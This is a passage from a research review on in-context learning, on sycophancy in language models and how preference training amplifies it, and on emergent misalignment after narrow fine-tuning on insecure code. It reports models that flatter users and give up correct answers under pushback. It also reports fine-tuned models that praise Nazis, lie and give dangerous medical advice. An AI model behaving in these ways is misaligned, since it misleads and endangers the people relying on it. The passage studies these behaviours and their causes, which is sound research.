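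The theory also predicts that the network should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression at every finite M, but this did not happen with 362 or more tasks. The network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately enough, its weights may become hard to change late in training, or gradient descent may depart from the Bayesian ideal here. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether training was too short, but point out that near the threshold the turning points came long before the end of the run. They reach no firm conclusion about the cause.

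### A formula for the time of the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a quantitative prediction. They studied line fitting, a labelling task and a task in which the network sees coloured balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the next colour. In each case they treated the network's answer as a weighted average of a memorising and a general predictor. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

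η = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL(M) − ΔK(M)^β,

and the memorising predictor's share of the answer is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The two are equally weighted when η is zero.

- ΔL(M) is the general predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. It measures how much evidence for memorising an example provides, and it shrinks as M grows.
- t^(1−α) describes how the evidence accumulates. For an ideal Bayesian learner it would be proportional to t. Networks learn less from later examples, because their loss falls roughly as a power of t, and the exponent α accounts for this. With α = 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.
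- γ converts training steps into evidence and absorbs details such as the number of prompts per step.
- ΔK(M)^β is the extra complexity of memorising. It is shorthand for ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K estimates the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the predictor. The memorising program must contain all M tasks. The exponent β determines how heavily the network penalises that length.

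The switch comes when the two terms are equal. Solving for t gives the replacement time

t* = [ΔK(M)^β / (γ · ΔL(M))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the exponent outside the brackets is 2, so doubling the ratio quadruples the time. Adding tasks increases the ratio because it raises the complexity of memorising and reduces the accuracy gained from memorising. In an invented example, if ΔK^β is 10 and γΔL is 0.1, the ratio is 100 and the switch comes at step 10,000. If adding tasks then raises ΔK^β to 15 and lowers γΔL to 0.075, the ratio becomes 200 and the switch moves to step 40,000.

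| Training steps (t) | Share of memorising, fewer tasks | Share of memorising, more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
| 8,100 | 27% | below 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | below 0.1% |
| 12,100 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 22,500 | 99% | 2% |
| 40,000 | above 99.9% | 50% |
| 90,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The share changes rapidly near the boundary, although the evidence grows smoothly. With fewer tasks, the share rises from 27% to 73% in 4,000 steps. The formula does not work at the very start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network already generalises. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after a mixture of the two predictors comes to describe the network well.

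### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, separately for each of 72 combinations of task and settings. Each combination covered 11 networks trained on 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted the formula to 80% of the pairs of t and M values and held back the rest, using the networks' answers but not their weights. For line fitting, the mean R², the share of variation that the formula explains, was 0.97. In the labelling task, the mean agreement between the formula's predictions and the networks' was 0.92. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

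Predicting when a particular network will switch is a harder test than fitting many checkpoints well. In the urn task, the replacement time grew more than proportionally with M, as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 to observe this. The last two observed times departed from the prediction because memorising advanced more slowly than the formula implied.

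These runs also needed a learning rate that fell during training. With a constant rate, networks tended to stop partway between the two predictors. In line fitting, a falling rate worked when the rate first rose to its peak over 500 steps, but failed when the rise took 5,000 steps. A forecast based on the formula would therefore have to account for the training schedule, which the formula does not represent directly.

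Wurgaft and colleagues' replacement time, which grows rapidly with the number of tasks M, marks when a network is halfway from the general solution to the other one. Two other studies measure when a network begins to leave the general solution, and that time grows more slowly. In Raventós and colleagues' four-layer networks, the step at which the answers came closest to ridge regression grew only as about M^0.47, so doubling M delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, an eightfold increase from 16 to 128 tasks delayed the lowest loss on new tasks by a factor of 5.7. With more tasks, a network may begin to leave the general solution only a little later but take much longer to reach the halfway point.

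### New tasks or more examples of old ones

A developer who collects "more data" may add new tasks or more examples of the same tasks. In these experiments, new tasks favour the general solution, while longer training on a fixed set of tasks favours the specialised one as long as task diversity is below the threshold. The urn results suggest that doubling both the number of tasks and the length of training would make the general solution last for a larger part of the run, because the time before the specialised solution replaces it would more than double.

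*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same dependence on M in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It compares training on 10 tasks with training on 100. The training loss falls steadily in both cases, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls throughout with 100.

Longer training has the opposite effect in modular addition, where memorising sums does not help a model with new sums. Memorising the lines or urns does help it with new prompts from the training tasks.

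### Four solutions in competition

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that a task can have more than two candidate solutions. They trained two-layer transformers on the kind of symbol sequences that Gibson and colleagues later used. In each sequence, one of M tables gives the probability of each next symbol. A network can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, and with both kinds it can recall a table learned in training or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

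| | Recall a table from training | Estimate from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single symbols | Narrows down which known table produced the prompt | Predicts common symbols more often |
| Counts of neighbouring pairs | Identifies the known table more sharply; best on training tables | Predicts what has usually followed the current symbol; best on new tables |

Two tests distinguish these solutions. The first shuffles the prompt, which destroys the information in the pairs but keeps the single-symbol counts, so it mainly affects a network that uses pairs. The second detects recall. The researchers gave the network prompts from a new table and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables.

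At medium M, the networks began with recall, moved to estimating from the prompt, and then slowly returned to recall. With 64 tables, the network first used single-symbol counts, then estimated from pairs, and after about 1,000 steps began to recall tables from pairs. These changes were not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly. Park and colleagues detected them by finding the mixture of the four solutions that best matched the network's answers on training tables. The same mixture predicted the network's performance on new tables, including its later decline.

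Small design changes altered the outcome. When each token stood for a symbol and the step that led to it, recall from single-symbol counts disappeared, because counting pairs had become easy. With two symbols instead of ten, the tables were so easy to store that the model rarely used the best general solution, even with 2,048 tables.

Wider networks also needed more variety to generalise. Park and colleagues found that networks four times as wide needed 16 times as many tables before the best general solution appeared. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, widening the layers that process each position separately favoured memorising, and the fitted β fell, consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity. In image labelling, however, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks.

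### Two mechanisms and a possible upper limit

Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on this task use different mechanisms for recall and for estimation from pairs. For estimation, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them, a mechanism called an induction head. For recall, the second layer averages information from all the pairs into a single list of numbers, called a task vector, which identifies the table. A later part of the network uses this vector and the current symbol to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the other sequence's table.

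*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes another explanation of transience, in which a network always moves towards the memorising solution and first learns a simplified version of it. The paper shows that this simplified version is close to the general solution, so the general stage is a form of underfitting. On this account, the network may have no separate general solution to lose. The separate mechanisms in the symbol task fit better with one solution replacing another, but line fitting could still work as the underfitting account describes. Under both explanations, the network's behaviour on new tasks changes in the same way.

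Researchers disagree about whether the general solution can become permanent. Raventós and colleagues claim that, above the diversity threshold, more training brings a network closer only to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reject this. When they trained line-fitting networks on 256 and 512 tasks, the networks' answers moved closer to ridge regression, but moved faster towards the memorising predictor. They expect these networks to move away from ridge regression eventually. However, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of more than 2,000 tasks for a network of the same width, so 256 and 512 tasks may be too few to test their claim.

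Gibson and colleagues estimated an upper threshold of about 7,000 tables, which suggests that enough task variety can keep recall from ever taking over. Below that threshold, the delay before recall took over grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − M)², where M is the number of tables. Going from 3,000 to 5,000 tables would quadruple the delay. In a simplified version of the recall mechanism, the threshold depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the part of the network that decodes it. Removing one layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold.

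This is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Their ΔL compares ideal predictors, and the ideal memorising predictor has an advantage at every finite M. A real network can only approximate that predictor. Once its best approximation is no more accurate than the general solution, memorising gives it no advantage and the replacement time becomes infinite. A forecaster would need to know both how much the network can store and how many tasks it was trained on to predict when this happens.

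### Limits on prediction

The formula requires the competing solutions to be known in advance. For the line and urn tasks, they can be derived mathematically. Even there, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to answers on the training tasks, and they assumed just two candidate solutions. They expect that extending the formula to the four solutions in the symbol task would be straightforward, but they have not tested this.

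Complexity is the hardest quantity to estimate. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a computer program, bundled it with any data it needs, such as the table of urns, and compressed the bundle with four standard file-compression programs. They took the smallest result as K. This method can estimate complexity before any network is trained, but it ignores that some operations are easier for a transformer than others. In three versions of the labelling task, the two bundles compressed to about the same size when M was small, although the networks clearly favoured memorising. The researchers multiplied the size of the general program by five to get a good fit. The local learning coefficient does reflect the network's design, but Carroll and colleagues could estimate it only for solutions their networks had reached.

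All these networks are tiny by current standards, and their tasks are easy to count. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Without such a division, a developer cannot tell how much of any new text increases M and how much only adds examples of tasks already in the training data.

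## Sycophantic and honest answers as training data grows

Researchers can write both competing solutions in line fitting as formulas, but nobody can do that for honest and sycophantic answering in a language model. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of a true or candid answer. An honest model and a sycophantic one therefore answer differently when the user is wrong, but give the same answer when the user is right or expresses no view. If the users in the training data are mostly right, both ways of answering fit the data about equally well.

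### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers test for several kinds of behaviour:

- Giving up a correct answer. The model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the test records whether the model changes to a wrong answer.
- Echoing an opinion. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Neither position is correct, so the test counts how often the model sides with the user, and 50% is neutral.
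- Flattery and excessive support. The user shows the model poor work, asks for advice or describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply validates the user where it should have criticised.

A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the right answer, so good factual tests of sycophancy use questions that the model answers correctly when nobody pushes it toward another answer. A model that never changes its answer is not necessarily honest, since it will also reject valid corrections.

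### How preference training can amplify agreement

The most common explanation of sycophancy starts with the human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which of two answers the raters will choose, and further training steers the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this process makes a model agree with false claims more often.

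The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

When a user makes a false claim, some possible answers agree with it and others correct it. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, we can calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average over all these pairs is positive, and the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, then agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average.

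The average log-odds can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose a prompt has one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth only 1% of the time. The log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the strong rejection of the tenth outweighs the nine mild preferences, and the average is about −0.09.

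In the idealised form of optimisation that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Agreement with false claims increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the model's answers before this training. This means that agreeing answers must be overrepresented among those with high rewards.

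In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has a reward higher by Δ than every correcting one. A model that agreed with probability p before training then agrees with probability

p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p).

With p = 20% and Δ = 1, agreement rises to 29% at β = 0.5, 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. With Δ = −1, it falls to 8% at β = 1. If the model never agreed with the claim to begin with, agreement stays at zero. When rewards vary within each group, the average gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only if optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on the highest-scoring answers, and a few extreme ones can reverse the effect.

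Shapira and colleagues tested how common the condition is, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

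This account assumes unlimited comparisons, so it has no term for the amount of data. More comparisons from the same raters would only help the reward model match their preferences more exactly. If those raters reward agreement, sycophantic answers could become more common than honest ones as comparisons accumulate. Testing the effect of the amount of data requires an experiment that varies it.

### Training on more preference pairs

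*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment on OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers published its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. The experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model gave up, averaged over the 11 objections. It was 12.5% after fine-tuning on example answers and 31.6% after the preference stage.

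That stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In effect, a response y has the reward

β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and β here controls the strength of the preference update.

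The dataset contains about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, a model with 32 billion weights wrote the chosen response and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. Nobody judged these responses, on the assumption that the larger model's answers are better. In another 125,000, a judge model picked the winner and loser from the responses of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

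Blank and colleagues trained new copies on random samples of the pairs written by the large and the small model. They also tested each copy with six more objections in which the user names a specific wrong answer.

| Preference pairs (n) | Gives way to a plain objection | Gives way when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 97.7% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 98.1% |
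| 50,000 | 27.3% | 98.0% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 98.4% |

With plain objections, sycophancy rose approximately as a power law. Between 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, it grew roughly as n^0.36, so doubling the data raised the rate by a little under 30%. About 75,000 pairs were enough to make the model as sycophantic as one trained on the whole dataset. The model's accuracy at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones followed a similar curve, so sycophancy rose as the model got better at its training task.

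The experiment cannot separate the effect of n from that of training steps, because each copy went through its sample once, so a larger sample meant more updates. It also has only one model for each n, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The effect also depends on the kind of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, the model gave in almost every time before it had seen any preference pairs, so more data could hardly raise that rate.

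### Why neutral data can teach sycophancy

The preference data contain almost no examples of the behaviour. A search found only 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and the model does not abandon a right answer in any of them. A judge model classified about 6% each of the chosen and rejected responses as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Raters' preference for agreement, the cause in Shapira and colleagues' account, therefore cannot explain this case.

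Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the responses. DPO rewards any trait more typical of the chosen writer than of the rejected one, including traits nobody intended to teach. The larger model backed down after 13.6% of plain objections and the smaller one after 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

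The trained model can become more sycophantic than the larger model it learns from. After training on all 125,000 pairs from the large and small models, it gave way to 38.1% of objections in the detailed results (35% in the paper's main text), compared with 13.6% for the larger model. Imitating the larger model would not produce this increase, but amplifying the difference between the paired responses could. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave a rate of 21.3%, while six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

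Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the contrast matters, but the swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full exam from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often ran out of space before naming an answer.

If a few bad examples caused the sycophancy, developers could remove them. To try this, Blank and colleagues measured how the two responses in each pair differed inside the model, and compared that with how the preference stage had changed the model internally on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 pairs that matched most closely hardly reduced sycophancy. In earlier research, removing 30,000 examples chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

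The curve for n helps to explain why filtering failed. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been written by the large and small models, 65,000 such pairs would have remained, enough for a rate of about 30%. Filtering could succeed only if some pairs had much more influence than others, and the researchers found little sign of that in a second test. They ranked pairs by how strongly each favoured the responses of a model told to yield to social pressure. With OLMo's usual training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

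### A switch or a steady slope?

The rate of sycophantic answers rises gradually with more training data, with no visible threshold. At 100,000 pairs, the model still keeps its correct answer after a plain objection in two thirds of cases, so the extra data has only partly shifted it from honest to sycophantic answering.

A smooth average can still hide sudden changes on individual questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that determine whether a suggestion changes a model's answer. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

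Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2, measured in natural log probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5% has a gap of 2.9 and keeps its answer. At 60% and 30%, the gap is 0.7 and the answer changes. If more training data gradually increased the push, the answers with the smallest gaps would change first. Each question would have its own crossover point, and the average rate of changed answers would climb smoothly.

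Blank and colleagues' test fits this picture because the models always gave their most probable answer, so the result on each question was all or nothing. The comparison is loose, though, because a plain objection doesn't include a rival answer, so its push can't be measured. Tracking the same questions across values of n would show whether individual answers change once and stay changed.

### Where sycophancy arises

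Blank and colleagues' results point to the preference stage, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested saved copies of three open models after pretraining (the base model), after fine-tuning on example answers, after the preference stage and at the end of training. They used SycEval to measure how often a model abandons correct answers to maths and medical questions when the user disputes them. They used the Perez tests to measure agreement with a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and ELEPHANT to measure excessive support in replies to requests for advice and to accounts of personal conflicts.

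| Test and model | Base | Fine-tuned | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
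| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every case, the fine-tuned model's score before that stage was at least 92% of its score afterward. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion tests for OLMo 3, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

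Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning data.

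This second argument is weaker evidence than the test scores, because examples from different training stages may not influence the model equally. Blank and colleagues got much more sycophancy from contrasting chosen and rejected responses than from fine-tuning on the chosen ones alone, so counting examples can understate the effect of preference training. In all three families, the chosen responses also evoked the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

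The two studies' results differ most clearly for OLMo 3 7B. Its preference stage raised sycophancy by 19 points in Blank and colleagues' test and by 3 in SycEval. A likely reason is that the tests use different rebuttals. SycEval's escalate from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, and can include a suggested answer. Blank and colleagues found that even before the preference stage, the model nearly always gave in when a rebuttal named an answer, so a test with strong rebuttals has less room to detect an increase.

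In October 2026, Yao and colleagues had already proposed that the word sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 saved models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Such claims already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. The researchers made ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated across families and question sets. In 196 of the 200 resulting cases, the same kind of claim had more influence on both the base and the released models.

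In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models that the researchers could test this way gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every group of questions. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6 and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named an alternative, most released models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a response to evidence should depend on the model's confidence.

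Models thus seem to learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining, and to give way in conversation during later stages of training. This explains much, but not all, of the earlier disagreement. In SycEval, base models abandoned 59 to 78% of correct answers in conversation. However, base models have not learned to hold conversations, and their results depend heavily on the test's format.

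The effect of the preference stage also varies between recipes and can go in either direction. All three studies found that Tülu 3's preference stage made the model give way less often under pushback. Blank and colleagues measured a fall from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the same prompts but replaced Tülu's preference responses with new ones from the same large and small models used for OLMo 3, the rate rose to 27.0%.

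This evidence doesn't show how much human preferences are to blame, because a preference stage need not involve human raters. For OLMo 3, models wrote the responses, and either a model or a fixed rule determined which was better. Human preferences may also have an earlier influence, since much of the fine-tuning data comes from models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

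### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that became a well-known case of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

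The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of the user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

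The standard tests did not detect the change. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good.

The case fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which the learned reward determines whether optimisation increases agreement. It also fits their conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do. It provides little evidence about the effect of the amount of data, because OpenAI changed the kinds of feedback and their relative weights at the same time. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment, not backed by published experiments that isolate each change.

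### Model size is a different variable

Larger models are often more sycophantic. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions 19.8% more often with 62 billion weights than with 8 billion, and another 10.0% more often with 540 billion. They suggest one possible reason, which is that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion.

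This changes what the network can compute, whereas a larger n changes the evidence that training provides. The effect of size also varies. In Blank and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 gave way to 27% of plain objections and the 7-billion version to 46%. Comparing small and large released models therefore cannot show what more data would do to one model, especially as their developers may have trained them on different data.

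### Training data that favours honest answers

Wei and colleagues also showed that targeted examples can reduce sycophancy. They turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a fictional user who agrees or disagrees with the claim, regardless of whether it is true. Copying the user's opinion doesn't help a model judge these claims, so the examples discourage sycophancy in the same way that counterexamples discouraged the shortcuts in grammar tasks.

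The researchers started with 100,000 examples and removed those whose claim the model misjudged when no user gave an opinion, because training on them could teach the model to agree or disagree at random. After 1,000 training steps on a mixture with ordinary instruction data, the models echoed users' opinions on politics and other subjective questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped accepting obviously wrong sums when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, got worse and accepted all the wrong sums, perhaps because it could not tell which claims were true.

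Much less data can be enough for a narrow task. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained SmolLM3 3B on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 100 others, with and without a misleading opinion from the user. Before training, the opinion changed 23% of answers. After fine-tuning on the correct answers, a method similar to that of Wei and colleagues, it changed 1%.

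Mytsyk and colleagues' own method needs no correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times and also predicts how common each answer will be. Training rewards answers that are more common than the predictions implied, and separately rewards accurate predictions. This reduced the share of changed answers to 4%, but used about 80 times as much computing as fine-tuning. With 100 test questions, the difference between 1% and 4% is only three answers. A version that rewarded only the predictions worked nearly as well, and Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain why.

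A low rate of changed answers can be misleading. In two of the runs, a side effect was that the model collapsed and gave the same answer to every question, so it never yielded to the user but was about 50% accurate. Another remedy, which adjusts only the parts of the network most involved in sycophancy, worked well with the instructions used in training. Under different instructions, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when the user gave an opinion and by 15 when the user gave none. The method based on predictions also had little effect on this test for three of the five models tested.

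Tests of these remedies mostly compare one amount of data with none, so they do not show how honesty grows with the amount of data. Success on factual questions also might not reduce flattery. Blank and colleagues cite research that found models represent agreement and flattery separately.

### Can more preference data cure sycophancy?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that models trained on preference data learn agreement with the user as a substitute for quality, because the two tend to go together in the answers raters prefer. When raters choose the better of two answers, they compress accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities into one choice, and the right balance between these depends on the situation. More comparisons would have the same defect, so Cheng holds that "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem". Cheng proposes relying more on judgements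 of what is wrong with an answer, such as a factual error, because people can check these one at a time.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports part of this claim. It assumes unlimited data, and a bias in the raters' choices still passes into the reward. If raters on average favour agreement with false claims, more comparisons from them will not remove the bias. But the analysis contradicts the general claim, because preference training reduces sycophancy wherever answers that correct a false claim earn a higher reward than answers that agree with it. They found this to be the case for most prompts they measured. They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level before preference training. The correction depends on a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they have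 not yet tested it in training.

In the experiments on open models, Tülu 3 became less sycophantic during its own preference stage, so training on comparisons does not necessarily push a model towards agreement. Giving weight to negative judgements is not enough to prevent sycophancy either. Cheng's evidence for using such judgements includes KTO, a method that trains on individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable. But when Blank and colleagues applied KTO to the OLMo 3 preference data, the model gave way to 33.6% of plain objections, slightly more than with DPO.

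The behavior the comparisons reward matters more than their number or format. Pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to an agreeable false one work against sycophancy, and adding more would strengthen that effect. In OLMo 3's data, the chosen response was usually preferred for being right about a false premise, yet the difference between the models that wrote the two responses still taught the model to give in to users. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

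## When narrow training data changes a model's general character

Training on preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even when almost none of the pairs show a model giving in to a user. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can change behaviour much more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful or faulty data.

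The model misbehaved only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that its misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### A narrow solution and a broad one

At least two solutions fit the insecure-code data. The narrow one is to write flawed code when a user asks for code. The broad one is to behave badly in general, which includes writing flawed code. Every training request is a coding task, so the two solutions give the same answers on the training data and differ only on other questions. If both solutions fit equally well, more data of the same kind can only strengthen the preference for the less complex one, as with Equal-Count and Nested in the bracket task.

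The narrow solution is a smaller change in behaviour, but it may not be simpler, because it also requires the network to confine the bad behaviour to code. Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the general one much easier to reach. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking also favours efficient solutions, and the free energy favours stable ones.

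Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest why the broad solution might be so easy to learn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

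On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss by making flawed code more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and never saw a bad answer written by another model. They take this as a sign that the broad behaviour draws on something the model already represents.

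Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found many stories about villains and domination. This search links the features to a kind of text, but showing that the text causes emergent misalignment would require training a model without it.

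These experiments identify part of the broad solution inside the network, which is stronger evidence than test scores alone. But fine-tuning of any kind can wear away a model's earlier safety training, so some bad answers may come from forgetting instead. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more broad misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. A learned bad character is unlikely to explain the effect of the popular answers. The researchers also compared the misaligned models with the pretrained versions from before any safety training. Their scores on individual questions were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3, so the misaligned models had not simply gone back to their earlier state.

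*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, says the cause of such broad generalisation is still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. A comparison with a model trained on matching good data is therefore essential.

### What longer training does

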